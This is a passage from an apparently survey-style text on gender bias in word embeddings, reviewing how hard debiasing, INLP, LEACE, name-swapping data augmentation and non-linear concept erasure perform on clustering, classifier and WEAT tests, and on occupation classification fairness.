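Contextual models raise the same problem in another form, since a noun's vector also reflects the sentence around it. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, made what they describe as the first attempt to separate the two kinds of gender in these models. They placed nearly 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French inanimate nouns in short, bland template sentences. Subtracting the average feminine vector from the average masculine one gave the cleanest grammatical gender direction. The result was cleaner with the templates than with Wikipedia sentences, where a word for the moon can carry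 poetic associations.

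## Whether the bias survives debiasing

After hard debiasing, *nurse* is as close to *he* as to *she*, but its nearest neighbors may still be *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*, as they were before. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether a word's position among other neutral words still reveals its original gender bias, using the hard-debiased Google News vectors and GN-GloVe, which confines gender to one number in each vector. They concluded that both methods were "mostly hiding the bias, not removing it".

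### Recovering the old lean

The researchers first scored every word by its projection onto the difference between *he* and *she* in vectors without any debiasing. For GN-GloVe, these were ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text. They left out the words that each method treats as gendered, such as *mother*, which left 26,189 words for hard debiasing and 47,698 for GN-GloVe. Then they tried to recover the old scores from the debiased vectors:

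| Test | Google News | Hard debiasing | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering accuracy, 1,000 words | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation with neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbours, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy, 4,000 words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The clustering test used the 500 words that leaned furthest towards *he* before debiasing and the 500 that leaned furthest towards *she*. The researchers split them into two groups without gender labels, using k-means, a standard method that puts nearby points together. If debiasing had removed the lean completely, about half the words would have ended up in the wrong group. Only 75 of the 1,000 did after hard debiasing, compared with one before. For GN-GloVe the number was 144, compared with none.

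The correlations come from a different measure of bias, which counts how many of a word's nearest neighbours leaned male or female before debiasing. After debiasing, words that had leaned male still had mostly neighbours that had leaned male. Hard debiasing had a larger effect on professions than on words in general. A profession's original lean accounted for 56% of the variation in its neighbours before debiasing and 37% afterwards (the squares of the correlations), a drop of about a third.

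For the last test in the table, Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender bias, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and had it predict whether each of the other 4,000 had originally leaned male or female. The classifier could draw curved boundaries, so it wasn't limited to patterns along one direction. Random guessing would have produced about 2,000 mistakes. The classifier made about 445 on the hard-debiased vectors, up from 70 on the originals, and about 139 on GN-GloVe, up from 54.

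This test comes closest to the harm that worries the researchers. They call gendered analogies "party tricks" and are more concerned about a program that learns from past hiring decisions. Such a program could favour men without ever seeing an applicant's gender, because it has learned to score CVs higher for words that men's CVs tend to contain. They didn't build one, but the classifier's accuracy shows that debiased vectors contain the information it would need.

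### The same tests with names, and in other embeddings

Gonen and Goldberg also repeated the three WEAT comparisons of career with family, mathematics with arts, and science with arts. Two of the original tests used words such as *she* and *brother*. Debiasing handles those words well, so the researchers replaced them with first names such as Amy and Greg. (*Amy* has no male counterpart in the way that *grandmother* does, so the equalising step has nothing to pair it with.)

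All three associations were still significant. After hard debiasing the *p*-values were 0, 0.00016 and 0.0467, the last of them only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. For GN-GloVe all three were below 0.01. But a *p*-value doesn't measure the strength of an association, and the researchers give no scores from before debiasing. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, ran the same three comparisons with names and report effect sizes:

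| | Google News | Hard debiasing | GloVe | Hard debiasing of GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.89 | 1.80 | 1.81 | 1.55 | 1.82 |
| Mathematics and arts | 1.82 | 1.57 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 1.21 |
| Science and arts | 1.57 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 1.02 |

The association of male names with careers survived in every embedding tested. The other two associations nearly vanished when Wang and colleagues applied hard debiasing to GloVe, although the one for mathematics had not been statistically significant to begin with. GN-GloVe, a method designed to isolate gender, made the mathematics association larger and statistically significant.

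Wang and colleagues also repeated the clustering test, using the 100, 500 and 1,000 most biased words of each gender. After hard debiasing, accuracy was 74% to 80% for the Google News vectors and 59% to 68% for GloVe. These results are better than chance but well below the 92.5% that Gonen and Goldberg reported in 2019, perhaps partly because Wang and colleagues did not scale the vectors to length one. With 1,000 words of each gender, accuracy for GN-GloVe was 99.9% with the coordinate that stores gender and 88.5% without it. Gonen and Goldberg's 85.6% is close to the lower figure, so they probably dropped that coordinate.

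Hard debiasing changed the clusters even less in Dutch. Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis (2020), in *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings*, applied it to six embeddings. They measured gender lean with *man* and *vrouw* (woman), because the Dutch word for *she* also means *they*. In five embeddings, clustering accuracy was at least 99.5% both before and after. Debiasing had more effect on some WEAT scores. In one of the five, the effect size fell from 1.76 to 0.95 for mathematics and arts and from 1.34 to 0.39 for science and arts. Those tests used words such as *grandma*. The career test used names, and its effect size fell only from 1.87 to 1.84. They suspect that names carry gender along different directions from words like *grandma*.

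Their sixth embedding, made with the program FastText, had a clustering accuracy of only 61% before any debiasing, even though its effect size for names and careers was 1.53. K-means splits words along whichever division is most prominent, which in that embedding was apparently not gender. So although a high clustering score is good evidence that the original bias can be recovered, a low score doesn't show that the bias is gone.

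### Why so much is left

Neutralising changes the similarity between two neutral words very little. If two vectors of length one have a similarity of *s* and gender components of *a* and *b*, their new similarity is

$$s'=\frac{s-ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

Occupations in the Google News vectors had an average gender component of 0.08. Debiasing would lower the similarity between two words with that component from 0.5 to 0.497. Even if both components were 0.3, the similarity would only drop to 0.45. Gonen and Goldberg therefore say that most pairs keep their old similarity "almost by definition".

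The invented three-number vectors used earlier to explain hard debiasing show how a stereotype can survive this. The first number is the gender component, with female as positive, and the table adds two more occupations to *nurse*:

| | Original | After neutralising |
|---|---|---|
| *nurse* | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| *receptionist* | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| *surgeon* | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.8, 0.6) |

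Debiasing barely changed the similarity between *nurse* and *receptionist*, which fell from 0.974 to 0.96. The similarity between *nurse* and *surgeon* rose from −0.54 to −0.28 but is still negative. After equalising, *nurse* and *surgeon* each have a similarity of 0.42 to both *woman* and *man*, so a test that compares occupations with those two words would show no difference between *nurse* and *surgeon*.

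The second number still separates them. A classifier trained with *receptionist* as a female-leaning word and *surgeon* as a male-leaning one would put *nurse* with *receptionist*. *Woman* and *man* both have a zero in this position, so it doesn't distinguish those two words. In real text, the second number might correspond to an occupation's type of workplace, or to the adjectives writers use for people in that occupation. Anything that correlates with gender in the training text can separate words in this way.

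The 2016 measure of indirect bias, β, captures almost none of this. For *nurse* and *receptionist*, β is 1 − 0.96 / 0.974, so by this measure gender accounts for only 1.5% of their similarity. The words may be similar for other reasons, or gender stereotypes may also have shaped the second and third numbers, but β cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Because of this, β gives a much kinder verdict on hard debiasing. *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon* describes a measure that is roughly the share of a word's 100 nearest neighbours for which β exceeds a threshold:

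| Threshold for β | GloVe | Hard debiasing | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.115 | 0.069 | 0.142 |
| 5% | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.052 |

Hard debiasing reduced the score by 40% at one threshold and about 60% at the other, while GN-GloVe made it worse. But the scores were low even in the original GloVe vectors, where few neighbours had a β above 5%, although many look stereotyped. For example, *housekeeper* was the 9th nearest word to *receptionist* and *hairdresser* the 15th, and *homemaker* was the 2nd nearest to *schoolteacher*. Either gender has little to do with most such similarities or β underestimates its role, and the results of Gonen and Goldberg make an underestimate more likely.

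The gender direction is also somewhat unreliable. Wang and colleagues retrained GloVe after doubling the sentences that contained *boy*. The difference between *boy* and *girl* changed in length by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man* and *woman*, and its angle to the other pairs' differences also changed. So the direction partly depends on how common the words are. A better estimate might help in real embeddings, but it would not change the second number in the example, where the direction is exactly right.

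### Removing more directions

Kresin and colleagues tried removing several directions instead of one from GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings. They applied principal component analysis to the differences between pairs such as *he* and *she*, and found that the first component accounted for about 48% of the variation, the first five for nearly 80% and the first ten for over 93%. They then removed the components cumulatively, starting with the largest.

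Direct bias fell almost to zero in all three embeddings once the first component was removed. This was almost inevitable, because the first component is an estimate of the gender direction. WEAT scores fell more slowly and unevenly as more components were removed, and the pattern differed between embeddings. Removing any one component on its own had little effect on WEAT scores.

Each further component that Kresin and colleagues removed also degraded the embeddings, moving the vectors further from their original positions and generally leaving words with fewer of their old neighbours. The researchers conclude that no number of components is best for every embedding and every measure. They plot their scores on normalised scales, which makes it hard to judge how strong the remaining associations were.

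The invented vectors suggest why removing more components may not help. The difference between *woman* and *man* is (1.4, 0, −0.2), so no component calculated from it can include the second number, which separates *nurse* from *surgeon*. Real embeddings are less tidy, and more word pairs would cover more directions. But pairs of gendered words can only capture how gendered words differ, and occupations may differ in other ways that also correlate with gender.

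### What subtraction can guarantee

There is also a mathematical result in favour of subtraction. Word2vec and GloVe can both be seen as compressing a large table *M* that records how strongly each pair of words is associated in the text. Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word *w* unbiased with respect to a pair of words *x* and *y*, such as *male* and *female*, if

$$M_{w,x}=M_{w,y}$$

By this definition, *door* is unbiased if its entries for *male* and *female* are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, subtracting from a word's vector its projection onto the subspace spanned by the pairs' difference vectors makes the word unbiased with respect to every pair. The result is equivalent to training on a text without the bias.

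The proof is short. Each entry in the table is the dot product of *w* with the other word's vector in its role as neighbour, which we can write as $x_c$ or $y_c$. The two entries are therefore equal when $w\cdot(x_c-y_c)=0$. If the vectors reproduce the table perfectly, and the two sets of vectors have the same geometry, then each neighbour vector is just the word's ordinary vector multiplied by a constant λ. This gives

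$$w\cdot(x_c-y_c)=\lambda\,w\cdot(x-y)$$

After the subtraction, *w* is at right angles to $x-y$, so the right-hand side is zero.

These conditions are hard to meet, because a few hundred numbers per word can't reproduce the whole table exactly. The 2016 algorithm also scales its vectors to length one and removes a single principal component, so the theorem doesn't cover it as published, though its equalising step gives a related guarantee for the pairs it equalises. The theorem also applies only to pairs on the list, so a word that is neutral between *man* and *woman* may still be closer to *policewoman* than to *policeman*. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why words still cluster by gender after debiasing.

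But clusters could survive even if the list of pairs were complete, because this definition of bias only concerns a word's relation to gendered words. Suppose writers used *nurse* equally often with *woman* and with *man*, but otherwise in the same kinds of sentences as *receptionist*. *Nurse* would be unbiased by this definition, but still close to *receptionist*. The theorem is therefore compatible with everything Gonen and Goldberg found.

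Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that hard debiasing has a separate problem in the classifier's list of gendered words, which included *wolf cub* and *Au Lait* but not *godfather*. They tested which strongly gendered analogies still held after debiasing:

| Words left alone during debiasing | Appropriate analogies kept | Stereotyped analogies kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 list | 16.5% | 80.0% |
| Chosen by Ethayarajh and colleagues | 94.9% | 36.7% |

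The subtraction was the same in both cases, so the difference is due to the choice of words. The comparison probably makes the newer method look better than it is, because that method used stereotyped analogies such as *doctor* and *midwife* to decide which words to debias. But a bad word list can't explain Gonen and Goldberg's clustering, neighbour or classifier results, because they removed the gendered words before running those tests.

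The theorem also gives a reason to be careful with WEAT results after debiasing. WEAT divides by the lengths of the vectors, which depend on how common the words are, so a word that is unbiased in the theorem's sense can still get a nonzero score. WEAT is also easy to manipulate when each list has only one word. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it rates *door* as more male than *curtain* when the attribute words are *masculine* and *feminine*, but more female when they are *man* and *woman*, with the largest possible effect size both times. Tests with eight names on each side are less sensitive to word choice, but names also differ in frequency, so the clustering and classifier results are stronger evidence than the three *p*-values.

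### Stereotype or meaning

Gonen and Goldberg accept that hard debiasing does what it was designed to do, calling it "a perfect solution" for removing the gender direction from neutral words. They object that this direction measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. They showed that a classifier can still recover most of the original bias, so nobody should rely on these vectors to be gender-neutral. Saying that debiasing hides the bias is slightly too strong, because the classifier made about six times as many mistakes after hard debiasing as before, and the gender clusters in GloVe became much less distinct.

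Some of the associations recovered after debiasing may not be bias. In the Google News vectors, the words that leaned furthest towards *she* before debiasing were *petite*, *mums*, *bra*, *breastfeeding* and *sassy*. Those furthest towards *he* were *rookie*, *burly*, *hero*, *training camp* and *journeyman*, and the top 500 also included *teammates* and *knee surgery*. Several of the female words are about clothes or babies. Many of the male words come from the sports pages, and an embedding would be worse if it no longer put *rookie* near *training camp*.

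Bolukbasi and colleagues said they wanted to keep associations of this kind, and gave words about fashion and football as examples. They also pointed out that *mathematician* and *geometry* both lean male but are similar for a good reason. Some of the clustering is therefore what they intended. But they also wanted to reduce gender associations among neutral words, and their evidence for having done so was a single comparison between *softball* and *football*. The much larger tests in the 2019 paper suggest that they did not succeed.

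A control experiment would help to separate the two. Words at opposite ends of almost any direction probably differ in many other ways. If someone removed the direction from sport to finance, the sports and finance words would probably still form two clusters, and nobody would say the method had hidden a bias. Gonen and Goldberg report no such comparison, so we can't tell from the 92.5% how much of what remains is about gender. Their results for professions are more convincing, because all the words are at least names of jobs. Even there, *nurse* has an obvious reason to be near *caregiver*, but its closeness to *receptionist* is harder to explain without a stereotype.

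In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, the first draft of the WEAT paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argue that no purely algorithmic method can remove prejudice. They use "bias" for any regularity that a program learns from data, including the pleasantness of flowers and the true share of women in an occupation, and call a bias a prejudice if it does harm. Since a prejudice differs from other biases only in its consequences, in their view, people have to decide what is harmful, using what they know about their society, and compensate for it.

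If this argument is right, hard debiasing can't remove prejudice just by subtracting a direction, and recovering a word's original gender association with a classifier doesn't by itself show prejudice. The argument may go too far, though. People can decide that *nurse* should not be closer to *she* than to *he*, and an algorithm can then carry out that decision. Bolukbasi and colleagues did roughly this with their word lists.

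In a blog post about the 2016 debiasing paper, Bryson (2016) asks who should make such decisions, and whether technology companies should set new norms for language. Programs that use altered meanings might change how people talk, perhaps for the better, but might also become harder to understand. Bryson calls the proposal "injected subliminal cultural change", which seems exaggerated, at least for hard debiasing. The method barely rotates the typical occupation vector and leaves most of its neighbours in place, so stereotypes survive, but the words also stay close to their old meanings.

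## Later debiasing methods and their limits

Gonen and Goldberg had trained a classifier to recover gender from vectors that no longer had a component along the gender direction. The next year, in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020), they and three colleagues turned that kind of test into a debiasing method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They train a classifier to predict gender, remove whatever it relied on from the vectors, and repeat until new classifiers do no better than chance.

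### Letting a classifier find the directions

INLP trains a linear classifier to predict gender from a set of labelled vectors. The classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a weight and decides by the sum. With two classes, the weights form a single direction, and the decision depends only on how far a vector extends along it. INLP subtracts that part from each vector, as hard debiasing does with the gender direction, which makes the classifier useless. A second classifier trained on the new vectors may still succeed using another direction, so INLP removes that one too and repeats the process. The output is a single matrix that performs all the removals at once and can be applied to any word, labelled or not.

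Ravfogel and colleagues projected the 150,000 most common words in a GloVe embedding onto *he* minus *she*, then used three labelled groups: the 7,500 words furthest towards each end and 7,500 words near zero. INLP therefore starts from much the same gender direction as hard debiasing, but uses it only to label words, and then looks for anything else that predicts the labels. They ran 35 rounds, each of which can remove up to three directions because there are three labels.

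Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words from 100% to 49.3%. Removing many directions is not enough by itself. Removing the differences between the ten word pairs of the 2016 study left accuracy at 80.7%, while ten rounds of INLP lowered it to 54.4%. After INLP, clusters of the most biased words no longer matched gender. The three WEAT comparisons with first names, which had remained significant after hard debiasing, were no longer significant (*p* = 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761).

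But a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in non-linear ways, still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. The type of classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used is also non-linear, yet it did no better than chance, so the failure of one non-linear classifier is poor evidence that another will fail. Neighbours changed less than clusters did. Across professions, the correlation between a word's original lean and the lean of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

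The WEAT results also look less impressive given how INLP changed the names. Before INLP, the words nearest to *john* were *james*, *william* and *paul*. Afterwards they were *deere*, *scatman* and *betjeman*. The words nearest to *sophia* changed from *anna*, *lydia* and *julia* to *hagia*, *antipolis* and *topkapi*. The damage was not general, since most words in a random sample kept sensible neighbours (*lawyers* stayed near *attorneys*). But WEAT uses names such as John to stand for men, and a name can lose its association with careers because it is no longer represented much like a person's name.

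Oddly, the vectors' correlation with human judgements of word similarity rose from 0.373 to 0.489 on one standard test after INLP. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that many words have a gender component unrelated to their perceived similarity, but they didn't test this. Word frequency might also explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing an embedding's most dominant directions, which largely encode frequency, also improved its scores. INLP may remove some of the same information.

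INLP may not need many rounds of projection. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues repeated the gender experiments with a single projection based on class averages. It hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as INLP and changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours, although INLP got better WEAT scores. Most of INLP's effects appeared after linear classifiers could no longer predict gender, so the researchers doubt that the extra rounds remove subtler bias.

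### Erasing gender in one step

Concept erasure means changing vectors so that a given kind of predictor can no longer recover some property, such as gender. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that linear predictors can no longer recover the property if and only if every class has the same average vector, which is why a single projection can be enough.

One half of the proof is short. Suppose men's and women's vectors have the same mean μ, and take any linear predictor $\eta(x)=b+a\cdot x$. Most training methods use a convex loss, for which the average loss over several predictions is never less than the loss at the average prediction. So within each class *z*,

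$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(\eta(X),z)\mid Z=z\bigr]\ \ge\ L(b+a\cdot\mu,\ z)$$

The right-hand side is the loss from predicting $b+a\cdot\mu$ for everyone. This constant is the same for both classes, so the linear predictor can't achieve a lower loss. If the class means differ, a linear predictor trained with an ordinary loss can use the difference.

Many transformations make the means coincide, including one that turns every vector into zeros. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, picks the linear transformation (plus a constant shift) that moves the vectors least on average:

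$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

*W* rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. *P* then picks out the part that correlates with the class, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. With two classes, the formula becomes easier to read. Write δ for the difference between the class means and Σ for the matrix that records how the numbers vary together. If Σ can be inverted, then

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta\cdot\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta\cdot\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

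LEACE moves every vector parallel to the line joining the male and female means, by an amount that depends on how male or female the vector looks, so that both means land on the mean of all the vectors. It requires no training. When LEACE was applied to BERT's vectors for short biographies, a linear classifier could predict people's gender no better than guessing, and the vectors changed much less than they did with INLP. Accuracy at predicting people's professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%.

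The guarantee has gaps, which four words with invented vectors are enough to show:

| Word | First number | Second number | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | female |
| B | −1 | −1 | female |
| C | 1 | −1 | male |
| D | −1 | 1 | male |

The female and male words have the same mean, (0, 0), so LEACE leaves these vectors unchanged, and a linear predictor trained with a convex loss gives every word even odds of being female or male. But multiplying the two numbers in each vector classifies all four words correctly, since the product is positive for the female words and negative for the male ones. A small neural network can learn to do the same.

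Even a straight line can classify three of the four words correctly, by calling a word female if its numbers add up to more than 1. The theorem still holds because it is about average loss. The one word the line gets wrong, B, is three times as far from it as the other words are, and a convex loss penalises that heavily. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to calculate the means, so a classifier may find some information about gender in new data.

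LEACE also does not address much of the 2019 criticism. With two classes, it changes vectors along only one line, as hard debiasing does, so *nurse* could stay close to *receptionist*.

### Changing the text instead of the vectors

If the associations come from the text, one can change the text and train new vectors. Counterfactual data augmentation, which Kaiji Lu and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a copy of the corpus with gendered words swapped, so that "the woman cleaned the kitchen" also appears as "the man cleaned the kitchen". To avoid nonsensical sentences, such as ones that call Queen Elizabeth "he", an improved version leaves a gendered word unchanged if it refers to a named person. But then "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive" appears twice with *he* and never with *she*, which could strengthen the stereotype.

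Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, swap names as well. They paired the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender in US Social Security records by how common and how gender-specific they are. Pairing *John* with a mostly neutral name like *Taylor* would undo part of the swap, and pairing a very common name with a rare one would distort the rare one's contexts. Instead of duplicating the corpus, they gave each document a 50% chance of being swapped, because duplicating everything would give nearly every word an even count, which no natural text has.

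They trained word2vec on the Gigaword corpus of newspaper text and on Wikipedia. In the Gigaword vectors, swapping with names reduced the WEAT effect size from 1.32 to −0.19 for mathematics and arts, and from 1.50 to 0.48 for science and arts. For male and female names with careers and family, it fell only from 1.74 to 1.45, even though the method treats names directly. One possible reason is that swapping makes a name share its contexts with its partner, not with the particular names on the other WEAT list. Swapping reduced the associations less in the Wikipedia vectors, where the effect size for science and arts was still 1.37.

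A classifier could still identify the original lean of 88.9% of the most biased words in the Wikipedia vectors. This result helps show how much of the recovered "gender" is just subject matter, which the 2019 tests left open. If the swapping were perfect, the words found near a given word would no longer depend on whether the people in the text were men or women, but *breastfeeding* would still appear near *babies*, and *nurse* near the adjectives writers use for nurses. The swapping was far from perfect, so some of the 88.9% may come from gendered words it missed. Much of the rest presumably comes from topics, including stereotyped ones.

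Swapping preserved legitimate gender information better than hard debiasing did. On analogies such as *boy* is to *girl* as *nephew* is to *niece*, the best version of hard debiasing raised the error rate from 9.3% to 27.1% on Gigaword and from 8.7% to 18.8% on Wikipedia. The swapped versions made no more errors than the original vectors, and agreement with human similarity ratings barely changed.

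The main drawbacks of word swapping are that someone must have the training text, retrain the vectors and supply the word pairs. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out that pairing *manager* with *manageress* treats *manager* as male, though the word is no longer specifically male, and that *uterus* has no male counterpart. Strict pairs also leave out non-binary people. The researchers suggest that swapping names could reduce racial bias too, but expect the names to be difficult to pair.

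### Comparing the clustering results

Double-Hard Debias, by Wang and colleagues, is based on the observation that word frequency distorts the gender direction. The method finds the main directions along which the most biased words vary. For each one, it removes that direction, applies hard debiasing and clusters the words. It then selects the direction whose removal gives the lowest clustering accuracy, which was the second for GloVe and the eighth for the Google News vectors.

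The clustering scores improved a lot, but the direction was chosen using the same kind of test on many of the same words. A low score also doesn't establish that the direction encodes frequency. Association tests give a more independent check, and the effect size for names and careers barely changed from its value after hard debiasing (1.55 to 1.53 for GloVe, and 1.80 to 1.73 for Google News).

Comparing methods takes some conversion. Ravfogel and colleagues and Hall Maudslay and colleagues report the V-measure, which is 100% when clusters match the genders exactly and 0% when they are unrelated. If mistakes are equally common in both groups and a share *p* of the words is in the right cluster, then

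$$V=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The converted figures in the last column are therefore approximate:

| Method and vectors | Published score | Words in the right cluster |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, GloVe | V = 0.31% | 53% |
| Swapping with names, Gigaword | V = 42.0% | 86% |
| Swapping with names, Wikipedia | V = 60.9% | 92% |
| Double-Hard Debias, GloVe | accuracy 59.5% | 59.5% |
| Double-Hard Debias, Google News | accuracy 56.7% | 56.7% |

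Hall Maudslay and colleagues describe their results as reductions in cluster purity of 58% and 39%. Both are improvements, but after the second, about nine in ten words still cluster with their original group, much as Gonen and Goldberg found for hard debiasing. Hall Maudslay's study also compressed the vectors to two dimensions before clustering them, which may affect the scores. INLP has the lowest score, but it is only a few points below Double-Hard Debias, and its classifiers were trained on about half the labelled words.

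### Why erasure costs meaning

Gender correlates with many other things people write about, so removing everything that predicts gender also removes some information about them. How much is lost depends partly on the method. Belrose and colleagues compared two methods for erasing part of speech, such as noun or verb, from BERT. INLP had removed 360 dimensions after 20 rounds and still hadn't finished, while LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions. *Shielded Representations* (2023) also notes that repeated projection keeps shortening the vectors and, with enough rounds, would reduce them to zero.

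Two methods with the same guarantee can also damage a model to different degrees. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method called SAL. Deleting the same number of random directions had no visible effect.

Some of the cost is unavoidable, however good the method. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove this for linear predictors when the property to erase is associated with the one to keep. Suppose a dataset contains only nurses and surgeons, whose average vectors are $m_N$ and $m_S$, and that men and women in the same profession have the same average vector. If a share $p_f$ of the women and $p_m$ of the men are nurses, the women's overall mean differs from the men's by

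$$(p_f-p_m)\,(m_N-m_S)$$

In a dataset of nurses and surgeons, 90% of the women and 10% of the men might be nurses. If men and women in the same profession have the same mean representation, the difference between the means for women and men is 0.8 times the difference between the means for nurses and surgeons. An eraser that keeps men and women equal within each profession can remove the gender difference only by giving nurses and surgeons the same mean, and then no linear predictor can tell the professions apart. If the eraser instead lets men and women differ within a profession, gender remains detectable among the nurses.

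LEACE only equalises the overall means, so it can leave this kind of trace. Working with face photographs and chest X-rays rather than words, He and colleagues found it in every model they tested. Their version of LEACE equalises the means within each group. This keeps more of the useful information, but you can still infer something about a person's likely gender from knowing that they are a nurse. Ravfogel and colleagues had also noticed the problem, and for the biographies they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession.

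### Non-linear erasure and newer language models

Erasure stops every predictor from recovering gender only if the resulting vectors are statistically independent of gender, a much stricter condition than having equal means. Saillenfest and Lemberger, who try to match the whole distribution of vectors across groups in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), call this "largely an open problem". Belrose and colleagues conjecture that solving it in general requires either knowing in detail how the data arose or destroying useful information. They reason that vectors could contain gender in encrypted form, which would be at least as hard to remove as to find.

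Real embeddings may not be that unfriendly. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a measure of dependence called HSIC, which they estimate as

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\text{trace}(KHLH)$$

*K* records how similar each pair of vectors is, *L* does the same for their gender labels, and *H* subtracts averages. With a suitable measure of similarity, the true value is zero only if the vectors and labels are independent, so it would detect the pattern in the four-word example. Obliviator trains a series of small networks to gradually reduce this dependence while trying to preserve the rest of the vector.

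After the best earlier method was applied to BERT's vectors for biographies, classifiers could still guess gender with accuracy 8 percentage points above chance, or 14 points when BERT had received extra training on professions. Obliviator, a newer method, brought accuracy close to chance in both cases. It did the same for race in tweets, where the race labels are a proxy based on dialect. But it also removed a lot of the information about professions, though less from the newer LLaMA and DeepSeek models' vectors than from BERT's.

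Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, lose less. They train one network to compress each vector and another to rebuild the original from the compressed version plus the person's gender. Because the second network gets gender for free, the compressed vector doesn't need to contain it, and an HSIC penalty discourages it from doing so. These are their approximate results on the biographies, at similar levels of erasure:

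| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, new method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 (1B) | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

A gender accuracy of about 56% is roughly chance here, so the LLaMA result combines the best profession accuracy with the least complete erasure.

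Simai and colleagues also prove that their method prevents any predictor from recovering gender if the rebuilding is perfect and the compressed vectors are fully independent of gender. Training doesn't guarantee either condition. The theory also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender, which is false for professions. Anyone who could read a person's exact profession from a vector could guess their gender better than chance, so removing gender must also remove some information about profession. Akbari and colleagues suggest that this trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a link in the real world. That may explain why DeepSeek loses less than BERT, but no model can avoid the loss entirely while nursing remains mostly female.

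Linear erasure is therefore nearly solved, at least for the data used to fit it. Non-linear erasure now works well against the classifiers tried so far, on labelled sets of biographies and tweets. These newer experiments remove gender or race from a vector for a whole text, and don't repeat the 2019 neighbour tests on words. Caution is still warranted for static embeddings, because most of the original gender pattern among the neighbours of profession words survived INLP, even when linear classifiers and clustering could no longer detect gender.

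## Whether debiasing vectors makes applications fairer

Bolukbasi and colleagues cared about the geometry of word vectors because of how other programs might use it. In their hypothetical search engine, the vectors that link *phd student* with *graduate research assistant* also rank John's page above Mary's.

This example makes it look easy for biased vectors to change a decision. The pages differ only in the student's name, so any difference in similarity determines their order. If the rest of the text differed too, the names might not affect the order. It also isn't clear that hard debiasing would help Mary, because it often leaves first names' associations in place. The 2016 study didn't test any applications, so the evidence comes from later experiments.

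### Sorting biographies by occupation

Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, used debiased vectors in a text classifier. Bolukbasi had led the 2016 study. They trained a neural network to predict people's occupations from short biographies, using a set of 397,340 biographies from the web that covered 28 occupations. The network received each biography as a sequence of GloVe vectors, which stayed fixed during training.

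To measure fairness, they compared how often the network recognised women and men who really had a given occupation *y*:

$$\text{gap}_y=\bigl|P(\hat Y=y\mid Y=y,\ \text{woman})-P(\hat Y=y\mid Y=y,\ \text{man})\bigr|$$

If the network recognised 80% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons would be 0.10. The table gives the average gap over all occupations. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could correctly guess a person's gender from the network's internal representation of their biography.

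| Vectors or text | Occupations correct | Average gap | Gender guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Hard debiasing | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Gender removed from every word | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |
| Original GloVe, gendered words deleted from the text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |

Hard debiasing made the program less fair, widening the gap by almost a third. Prost and colleagues give one figure for each set of vectors, with no margin of error, so some of that increase may be chance, but their explanation for it is convincing.

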